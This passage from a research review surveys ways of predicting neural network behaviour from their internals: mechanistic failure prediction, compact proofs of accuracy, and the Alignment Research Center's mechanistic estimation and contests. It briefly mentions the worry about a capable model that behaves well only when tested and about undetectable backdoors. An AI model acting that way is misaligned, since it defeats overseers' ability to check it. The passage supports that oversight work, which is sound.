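Success on one shifted test may not predict success on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested two families of language models on several shifted datasets during further training. After controlling for performance on familiar data, they found that results on two shifted datasets could be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the model. A head that forecasts behaviour under one shift therefore needs to be tested again under another.

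Each check requires many comparable models that differ in the behaviour of interest, and developers of large language models seldom have them. Retraining a large model many times is expensive, and the copies might not vary enough. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different seeds became more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. Models that make similar predictions on ordinary text can still follow different rules on shifted inputs, as the BERT copies did, but there is less visible variation among them to learn from.

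### A failure predicted from one model's mechanism

A detailed account of a single model can also lead to a prediction, without other models to compare it with. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens and isn't directly given the number of characters in each, so it has to calculate the length of a line. Gurnee and colleagues found that it adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, compares the total with the width of earlier lines, and then checks whether the next word will fit in the remaining space.

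They tested this account by changing the model's activations. In one passage with lines of up to 50 characters, the model had reached character 42 and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit, so the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Replacing the activations for 42 characters with those for other counts changed whether the model broke the line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that, in another language model, removing three directions that contained the character count made line breaks much less accurate.

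The heads that do the counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in records of changes to computer code they attended instead to "@@", which serves there as a separator. The prediction was that if the heads start counting from "@@", putting it in ordinary prose should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues inserted it into the passage about aluminum without changing the length of the line. The heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

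As a control, they tried 180 pairs of characters in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and a line break usually remained the model's top prediction. A few, such as ">>", also disrupted the prediction badly, and most of these were associated with code. Pairs that drew more attention from the heads tended to affect the line break more.

The account predicted which input would cause a failure and roughly what would go wrong, but not how far the probability would fall. Producing it took a long investigation of one narrow skill. Someone without the account could have found similar failures by testing the same 180 pairs, but would first have had to suspect that two stray characters could affect where a line ends.

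## Turning an explanation into a proven performance bound

Any of the forecasts described so far could have been wrong, so researchers had to run the networks to check them. Someone who understands a network may instead be able to prove something about its behaviour, for instance that it answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) propose judging an explanation by how short a proof it permits and how high a minimum accuracy that proof establishes.

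Proving how accurate a network is requires no understanding of the network if the proof can be long. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but most networks have far too many inputs for that. A proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work, but it is called "vacuous" because it holds for any network. An explanation is useful when it makes possible a proof that is much shorter than a complete check and still guarantees accuracy well above zero.

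### Length, tightness and the worst case

Each proof combines a computer program with a mathematical argument. The program computes a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any network of the same design, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Running the program is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure its tightness by dividing the proven accuracy by the true accuracy.

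The argument holds for any network of that design, so a mistaken explanation can make the guarantee low but not false. This requires the program to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

The switch network shows how this loosens the bound. Suppose that an output above one half counts as "exactly one switch is on", and that the weight leading out of h3 is 0.6 instead of 0. Suppose also that the person writing the proof understands h1 and h2 but knows only that h3 lies between 0 and 1. When exactly one switch is on, h3 can only raise the output, so the answer is certainly right. When the switches match, h3 might raise the output from 0 to 0.6, so the proof has to count both of those inputs as errors. The proof therefore guarantees only 50% accuracy, while the true accuracy is 75%, because h3 is in fact 0 when both switches are off.

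In intervention experiments, researchers usually test unexplained parts less strictly, by setting them to zero or to a typical value and checking whether the network still works. This shows whether those parts matter on the inputs tested, but they could still matter on others.

Gross and colleagues also count a proof's unexplained dimensions, the numbers someone would still have to look up, even with the explanation, to describe the network's behaviour fully. An unexplained component that turns each of 64 possible inputs into two numbers adds 128 to the count.

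### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers differ only in their random seeds. Training used fewer than 2.5% of the about 16.8 million possible sequences, and the transformers are right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

The models all work in roughly the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, regardless of its position or the last number in the sequence. In the sequence 20, 5, 17, 18, the 20 gets about 90% of the attention. In 20, 19, 19, 19, it gets only about 53%, and the rest goes to the 19s, which are the wrong answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but all four numbers are that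 small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

A direct path also carries the last number to the output without passing through the attention head, but it has little effect. The order of the numbers has little effect too. Accuracy barely changed when the researchers removed the influence of order on attention.

### From a complete check to shorter proofs

The complete check takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. It treats the network as a black box that gives each of 2²⁴ sequences a score for each of 64 possible answers, so it leaves 2³⁰ dimensions unexplained.

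The next proof is called cubic because the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of how many different numbers are possible, which is 64 here. It relies on attention taking a weighted average, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. To cover the sequence 20, 5, 17, 18, the program checks simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 20, 5, 5, 18 and 20, 17, 17, 18. If the network gets all of these right, it must get the original right. No sequence in the check has more than three different numbers, and the program uses the worst case for their order. This proves an accuracy of 95.3% in about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than the complete check.

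The sub-cubic proofs don't check every combination of three numbers, so they need more of the explanation. For each pair of largest and last numbers, the program assumes the worst case for the other numbers, provided they are at least some minimum distance below the largest. Those numbers can do little harm because attention falls off quickly with distance from the largest. The program counts any sequence with a smaller number inside that distance as an error, even if the network gets it right. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this rule alone counted about 6.9% of sequences as errors. The best of these proofs guarantees 70.2% accuracy in about 2²¹ operations.

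That figure depends on a refinement in how the program combines worst cases. Suppose two parts of a network respond to the same number. When the number is high, one part adds 5 to a score and the other subtracts 5, and when it is low they do the reverse, so the total is always 0. A program that finds each part's worst case separately gets −10, which could happen only if the number were high and low at once. The refinement takes the average effect of the shared number out of one part and adds it to the other before finding the worst cases, which gives the correct total of 0 here. Without it, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9%, with about the same amount of computation.

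| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete check | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to one pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the remainder | 2²² | 28.4% | 2¹² |

The amount of computation saved grows with the size of the input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, a complete check would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy.

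But anyone who wanted to know the accuracy of such a network would use sampling rather than attempt a complete check. Gross and colleagues did so themselves when they estimated the true accuracy at 99.5%. With 10,000 random runs, the typical error of that estimate would be below 0.1 percentage points, which makes it a much better prediction of average accuracy than "at least 88.4%".

The proof offers certainty instead, and it also covers some changes in the input distribution. The program bounds accuracy separately for different groups of sequences, so anyone can reweight the groups to match another distribution over the same numbers. The new guarantee may be weak if that distribution favours sequences for which the program could not prove a useful bound.

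### What understanding buys at a fixed length

Across the 102 proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried, those that used more understanding of the network gave looser bounds. This is because shorter proofs use more understanding but also simplify the network more. A trained network is never exactly as simple as its explanation, so each simplification discards something, and the bound has to cover the worst case for whatever was discarded.

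Among proofs of similar length, those based on a better understanding of the model give tighter bounds. Refining how worst cases are combined doubled the guarantee while barely lengthening the proof. This works because the explanation shows which effects hardly vary.

A comparison between networks supports the same conclusion. The attention scores form a table of 64 rows and 64 columns, with one row for each possible last number. If the last number made no difference, every row would be the same, and a single pattern would describe the table. In the trained networks, the leading pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, though the ratio varies between networks. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the table with this one pattern, and they gave tighter bounds for networks in which it was more dominant. For the simplest of these proofs, the fitted line gives a tightness of about 0.54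 at a ratio of 500 and 0.59 at a ratio of 750. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness.

### How small errors compound

Removing the main patterns from the attention table leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. In the network studied most closely, this remainder changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder is nearly harmless.

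Proving that with little computation is hard. The remainder is the product of four matrices (tables of numbers), and multiplying them out is one of the computations that a shorter proof has to avoid. The program can instead measure each matrix separately and multiply the results. One measure is the largest singular value, the most that a matrix can stretch any input. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is quicker to compute but never smaller than the largest singular value.

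| How the program limits the error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply them out, then take the largest singular value | 10.7 |
| Take the largest singular value of each and multiply | 43 |
| Take the Frobenius norm of each and multiply | 2,732 |

An error of 43 would equal about six steps between consecutive numbers, and an error of 2,732 would equal nearly 400. The numbers only run from 0 to 63, so a proof that had to allow for the larger error would guarantee nothing.

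Multiplying the four matrices' separate measures assumes that each matrix produces exactly the input that the next one stretches most. In the real network, the matrices don't line up this way, and the errors mostly don't build up. But the proof can use that fact only if someone can show it without doing the full multiplication. Gross and colleagues found a better shortcut that limits the error to 97 in time proportional to the number of weights. Proofs that used it for the attention scores guaranteed 31.6% on average.

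### Other small networks

The networks that find the largest number have no ReLU layers, which hold many of the weights in ordinary transformers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) extended the method to a network with 512 ReLU units. The network adds numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, but had checked what happens inside the layer by trying every input.

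Yip and colleagues found that the units together approximate the area under a wave-shaped curve, with each unit contributing one rectangle. From this they derived an upper limit on the layer's approximation error without running the layer on every input. The limit was 48% to 70% of the quantity being approximated, depending on the wave's frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. Much of the difference arises because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave holes in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know about this cancellation but have no quick way to calculate its size.

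Proofs can also help researchers choose between rival explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss two conflicting analyses of networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. For this group, the network receives two reorderings and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as performing both.

According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) used the same set-up but concluded instead that each unit treats reorderings in the same family alike. One such family is all the reorderings that move the second object to fourth place. When the combined result falls outside a unit's family, the unit raises the scores of the answers outside that family.

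Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, turned the family explanation into a proof and tested it on 100 networks. The proven lower bound on performance was 0% for all of them. They could not get a useful bound from the matrix explanation either, which does not explain what the ReLU units do. They then developed a fuller explanation that accounts for the observations behind both, including how the units fit together.

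The proof first builds an idealised network that follows the new explanation exactly. This network is so symmetrical that one run is enough to check it on all 14,400 pairs of reorderings. The program then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 10 points in the ideal network and the difference can't exceed 6, the right answer also wins in the real one. If the difference could be 12, the program counts the pair as an error.

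The average guarantee was 50.4%, but about half the networks got a guarantee close to 100% and most of the rest got 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the units it requires. The other 55 had an average guarantee of 91.7%. The failed proofs had led them to networks that worked differently, although all 100 fitted the observations behind the two earlier explanations.

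Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that had seemed to support the family explanation on a network where it could not be true, and the results again seemed to support it. A tight bound is therefore stronger evidence for an explanation than those interventions were. A vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because translating an explanation into a proof involves choices, and a different translation might have given a non-vacuous bound. The family explanation, for example, scored zero even though it contains correct observations.

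The practical saving was small. The new proof took 0.75 seconds on average and the complete check took 2.20.

### Larger models

Nobody appears to have proved a useful minimum accuracy for a whole language model this way, even a small one. One obstacle is that researchers had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe that would remove that need. The recipe starts from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to describe many layers at once. The main test case was TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories.

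The proof goes through the model layer by layer and keeps track of how far the crosscoder's description might be from the real activations:

error after this layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error

Here *K* is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If *K* were 2 and every layer added an error of 0.01, the error bound after ten layers would be about 10, a thousand times what one layer adds. New errors arise mainly because several features affect the same unit, while the proof tracks only the strongest and treats the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature strength at a unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the activations. Bounds within a single layer of ReLU units were then informative, but the bound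 for the whole model was still vacuous.

Other researchers have obtained guarantees for larger models by proving something narrower. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied language models including OpenAI's GPT-2 and proved limits on how far a sparse autoencoder's output can differ from the activations it is meant to reproduce. Each limit applies to one layer and to a region around the activations produced by one sentence and its paraphrases. These guarantees cover whether an explanation matches the model near particular inputs, but not how often the model is right.

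Even these narrower guarantees were weak. In GPT-2's first layers, the proven limit was about as large as the changes that paraphrasing made to the activations, and it grew in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder for one middle layer to suit the proof cut the limit by about 90%. But of the 20 features most active on the original sentence, only two or three could be proven to remain among the most active. The weakness comes partly from GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases.

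Gross and colleagues argue that proofs are hard to scale up because large networks are hard to understand, and that bounds will improve as explanations do. Their own results on compounding errors give some reason to doubt this. They suspect that there is often no short explanation, which a human could understand, of why noise doesn't build up from layer to layer. If so, an explanation could capture everything there is to understand about a network and predict its behaviour well, yet still yield a vacuous bound. They suggest assuming that unexplained parts behave typically instead of as badly as possible, which would replace the guarantee with an estimate.

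## Estimating average behaviour from the weights without running the model

An estimate without a guarantee can still be useful if it is usually close. But sampling already gives good estimates of a network's average output, and it requires no understanding of the network. *Competing with sampling* (2025), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), therefore requires that an explanation let someone deduce the average output at least as accurately as sampling would with the same amount of computation. ARC calls an estimate deduced in this way mechanistic.

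Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often it behaves in a certain way. Suppose a network gives a harmful output only when three conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million, and someone has worked out from the weights that the conditions are independent. The chance of a harmful output is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by sampling outputs directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three chances separately would take only about three million.

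ARC expects a program, rather than a person, to read these explanations and calculate the estimate, so an explanation could be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible. An internal account of this kind might predict a model's behaviour without anyone understanding the model.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling. Its matching sampling principle states that every network design has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has a short explanation, such that for any tolerance ε:

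E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]]

- M_θ is the network with weights θ. Its input has two parts, *c* and *x*, which are both random strings of bits, and its output is a number.
- *c* is the context, the part of the input that stays fixed while the estimator works out one average.
- *x* is the rest of the input. E_x and Var_x are the average and variance of the output over all values of *x*, and E_c is an average over contexts.
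- π is the explanation. Its length can be at most a fixed multiple of the length of θ.
- G is the estimator, a program that takes θ, π, *c* and ε and returns an estimate.

The left side is the estimator's mean squared error. The right side is the error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The estimator may take only about as long as those runs. If ε is 0.01, it has to match the accuracy of 10,000 runs in roughly the same time. The principle also requires the estimator to be mechanistic.

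The context prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer. Without it, *x* would be the whole input, and each network would have only one average to estimate. With a context of 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to list in an explanation about as long as the weights. If the switch network has dials, *c* could be the position of the first dial and *x* the position of the second. The explanation would then have to help estimate the average output for any position of the first dial.

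ARC defends the principle by arguing that a large departure from a simple guess must have a reason. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a program with a 100-bit input should answer yes half the time, but it actually does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several steps of the program reuse the same bits, the explanation can include that fact, and the estimator can use it to correct the estimate without running the program.

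Alternatively, perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a yes. The 49% figure itself has no explanation, but if the estimator is told which bits matter, it can check all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can check those and assume that the rest are evenly split. This is only somewhat more accurate than 512 random runs, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, because they have more structure.

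This is a bold conjecture. In their paper on wide random networks, Wu and colleagues point out that it would let someone use the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of two chess-playing networks' strategies to estimate how often one beats the other, without having them play.

The principle is also only a claim that an explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. In ARC's second version, a program builds the explanation while the network trains, in time proportional to the training time. The comparison with sampling leaves out this computation, which would be enormous for a large model. The method would therefore be worthwhile only for someone who wanted a great many estimates, or estimates that sampling could not provide.

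The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to watch training because the finished weights may not be enough. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Analysing weights scrambled this way would be hopeless. Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors pose a similar problem.

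### What counts as mechanistic

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. The working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View* is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either in the whole model or in any part of it.

Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network with 20-bit inputs has an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for the other inputs, of which there are about a million. If the output is always 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, but the estimator can't return 1 without that explanation. The estimator can use randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of the rest.

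This rule does not allow the assumption that new inputs are like the tested ones, which every forecast from past behaviour relies on. ARC worries most about a capable model that behaves well whenever someone tests it.

ARC also tried to find a formal substitute for the word "mechanistic". The squared error of sampling after *N* runs is σ²/*N*, and the sum of these errors over *N* = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit. ARC's researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that the sum stays finite. If so, they might have been able to find mechanistic estimators by looking for estimators whose squared errors have a finite sum.

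In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (2026) that this stronger conjecture is very likely false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one version of it, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. Another weakness of the formal test was that sampling with evenly spread inputs often passes it, even though this method isn't mechanistic. The matching sampling principle, which requires mechanistic estimates only to do as well as sampling, is still open.

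### Passing a distribution through a layer

ARC's main method, cumulant propagation, tracks a summary of all possible inputs through the network instead of running the network on particular inputs. The summary consists of cumulants, which are grouped by order. First-order cumulants are the means of the activations. Second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances, where a covariance measures how much two activations rise and fall together. Third- and higher-order cumulants are all zero for a bell-shaped normal distribution, so they describe departures from it, such as lopsidedness.

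The switch network shows how this works. Suppose each dial takes an independent value from the standard normal distribution. Their sum is then normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The unit h1 receives this sum, and h2 receives the sum minus 1. If the input to a ReLU is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average output is

μ · Φ(μ/σ) + σ · φ(μ/σ)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. A similar formula gives the variance.

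| Unit | Mean before ReLU | Variance before ReLU | Mean after ReLU | Variance after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5642 | 0.682 |
| h2 | −1 | 2 | 0.1996 | 0.240 |

The network's output is h1 − 2·h2, so its average is 0.5642 − 2 × 0.1996, or about 0.165. This calculation is exact apart from rounding and required no runs. Sampling would need about 170,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.001.

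Approximations become necessary with a second layer. Suppose the output goes into another ReLU. The formula now needs the variance of the output, which depends on the covariance of h1 and h2. The simplest version of the method takes the covariance before the ReLUs and multiplies it by each unit's chance of being active, which gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.24. The estimated variance of the output is then

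0.682 + 4 × 0.240 − 4 × 0.240 ≈ 0.68

But the true covariance is 0.367, and the true variance is only 0.17. Using a variance of 0.68, the method estimates an average of 0.42 after the second ReLU, about twice the true value of 0.215. Even with the correct variance, it would estimate 0.26, because it treats the output as normally distributed, while the real output never exceeds 1 and has a long tail below zero. Tracking third- and higher-order cumulants can help correct this error.

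The switch network is a hard case because h1 and h2 respond to the same sum. In a wide network with random weights, each unit adds up many nearly unrelated numbers, so its input is approximately normally distributed. The covariance between two units is also small, typically around 1/√*n* in a network *n* units wide. The method's errors therefore shrink as the network gets wider.

### Wide random networks

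The general method dates from 2022, but the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) says several new details were essential to its accuracy. One is to calculate the variance of each unit separately from the covariances between units, which are easier to approximate. When Wu and colleagues removed this detail and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

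Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks whose weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/*n*. Both concern the average output of one such network, given its weights, over normally distributed inputs. The error is averaged over the random choice of weights. The number of layers is fixed while the width *n* grows towards infinity, and the tolerance ε may shrink no faster than some power of 1/*n*. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes ReLU, though they expect that the proofs can be extended.

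- Matching sampling: the method achieves a mean squared error on the order of ε² in time on the order of *n*²/ε², the same as sampling.
- Beating sampling: if ε² is at most on the order of 1/*n*², a modified method needs time on the order of only *n*/ε², which is faster by a factor equal to the width.

Both theorems ignore constant factors, so they don't establish how wide a network must be before the method beats sampling. Tracking more cumulants makes the method more accurate. If it tracks them up to order *K*, its squared error is on the order of 1/*n*^*K*. But a network 256 units wide has about 17 million third-order cumulants in each layer, counting repeats. The modified method is faster because it stores the table of highest-order cumulants in compressed form.

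The experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the modified method's squared error was around 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, it was usually 10 to 100 times lower, and sometimes more than 100 times lower. With eight layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Sampling with evenly spread inputs improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. However, most of the method's running time went on steps that add little to the operation count. Wu and colleagues think better programming could fix this.

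The method was especially good at estimating small probabilities. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks to output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output was a probability. The method used about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The method's relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, and it outperformed every baseline until the probabilities fell to about 1 in 57 million.

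A formula that estimates a network's average behaviour from its weights can also be used for training, since gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the estimated behaviour. Wu and colleagues trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide, without running either on sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less accurate as training made the weights less random.

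All the networks in the theorems and in the comparisons with sampling were untrained. They perform no task, so their average outputs are of no interest in themselves. Training can also create units that respond to the same things, as h1 and h2 do, and the theorems do not cover such networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) work on other problems, such as estimating what fraction of true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. These problems have the same limitation, because they have random parts but no learned ones and so need no explanation π.

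### A contest on deeper networks

Depth is a problem even when the weights are random. Sampling error does not increase with the number of layers *L*, but Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of their method grows like (*L*/*n*)^*K*. In late May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, opened the warm-up round of a contest to find better methods. Contestants could use any approach, including sampling, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. ARC predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

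The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and the best methods tended to be variations on sampling (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). *A technique census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published entries. Methods that tracked only means and covariances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Each layer added a small error to the estimated means, which later layers passed on without reducing. The benefit of tracking third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32.

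In an update to the survey, jamesrahenry describes a better mechanistic method that a team called Puffi found. At layer 32, the method's squared error was 77% lower than that of third-order cumulants, but still about eight times that of sampling with carefully spaced inputs.

The same team had more success using the weights to correct an estimate from a sample. They estimated the average activations at layer 9 from the weights and compared them with the averages in their sample. The difference indicated how unrepresentative the sample was, and they used it to adjust the final estimate. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 17.6% (95% interval 7.8% to 26.3%) and improved the estimate on 34 of 50 networks. Partial knowledge of the internals therefore modestly improved a strong behavioural estimate.

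For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to help methods based on cumulants. A combination of methods did well in this phase too. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that gives 75% of the weight to an estimate from covariances and 25% to one from sampling. The combined estimate is more accurate than either alone.

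### Small trained networks

Trained networks are difficult even when they are tiny. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family that reads a list of numbers and reports the position of the second-largest. These networks read one number at a time. After each number *x*, they update their inner units *h* by the same rule:

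new *h* = ReLU(*A*·*h* + *B*·*x*)

Here *A* and *B* are tables of weights. After the last number, a third table turns *h* into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 1 error in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
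| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

In a list of two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of the 10-weight network for this task by hand. Its two units end up holding ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁), where *x*₀ is the first number and *x*₁ the second. For the list 3, 5, the units hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

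The trained network only approximates this. Its score for the second position minus its score for the first is always

*a*₀·*x*₀ − *a*₁·*x*₁

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the regions, one of the two is larger in a way that guarantees the right answer. In the other two they would have to be equal for perfect accuracy, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same, in two thin wedges along the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. Together the wedges span about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is

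1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This estimate is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

Even the 32-weight network has too many regions for ARC to consider checking each one a satisfactory explanation. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. They consider the network more or less understood, and they hand-built an improved version that is right 99.99% of the time.

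ARC's researchers could explain only some parts of the 432-weight network. One of its 16 units holds roughly the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. After the network reads 2 and then 7, for example, these units hold about 2 and 5. Three more units compare the latest number with the maximum of all or most of the numbers so far. This was enough for ARC to design a larger network that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 units have many strong connections and no clear role, and the researchers had no way to account for the errors in their approximations.

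The researchers understood a good deal about how the network worked but could not use this to calculate its accuracy. Sampling takes very little compute here. One run takes about 3,000 multiplications, and 10,000 runs would estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has invited other researchers to try. To rule out a lucky guess, a method has to do well on average over many slightly altered copies of the network.

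### Surprise accounting

A method could match sampling without fully explaining a network. ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, adds up how much remains unexplained. A result that had probability *p* beforehand has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds has a surprise of 1 bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance has a surprise of 11 bits.

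For the 10-weight network, the count is as follows.

| Step in the explanation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the units, which doesn't change what the network does | 0 |
| Check whether each of the 10 weights is positive or negative, and whether each of the 4 in table *A* is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the form of the score difference | 0 |
| Check which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
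| Find that they agree to one part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 |
| Surprise that remains in the network's accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into choosing its weights. ARC reasons that training accounts for that much coincidence, so the explanation should not need any more. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible for this network, because training probably had to make *a*₀ and *a*₁ nearly equal in those two regions. This figure is a judgement, because ARC did not measure the amount of optimisation.

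The test prevents a long list of checks from counting as understanding. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking each region of a much deeper network would require more bits than its weights take up. Training cannot have used that many bits, because it set only the weights.

### From random networks to language models

ARC's plan is to start with methods for random networks and adapt them to each step of training. By late 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the output weights are trained. Cumulant propagation is not expected to work on these networks, because trained output weights can make the high-order cumulants the largest. The explanation would instead contain tables that describe the network as a polynomial, and a program could build up these tables during training.

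Progress on trained networks has been slow since then. In a June 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center said it did not fully understand any non-trivial problem that required finding learned structure and using it in an estimate. It called continued failure to find good small examples "a huge red flag".

The estimates also need a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a normal distribution. One is available for the small networks, but nobody has one for the messages people send to a language model. ARC is willing to learn about these inputs from samples. It reasons that training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, but has not shaped the inputs that way. It had done little concrete work on this problem.

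Running GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, on randomly generated maths problems shows that it solves most of them, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works, as ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, acknowledges in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Christiano divides ARC's hopes into two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

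## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

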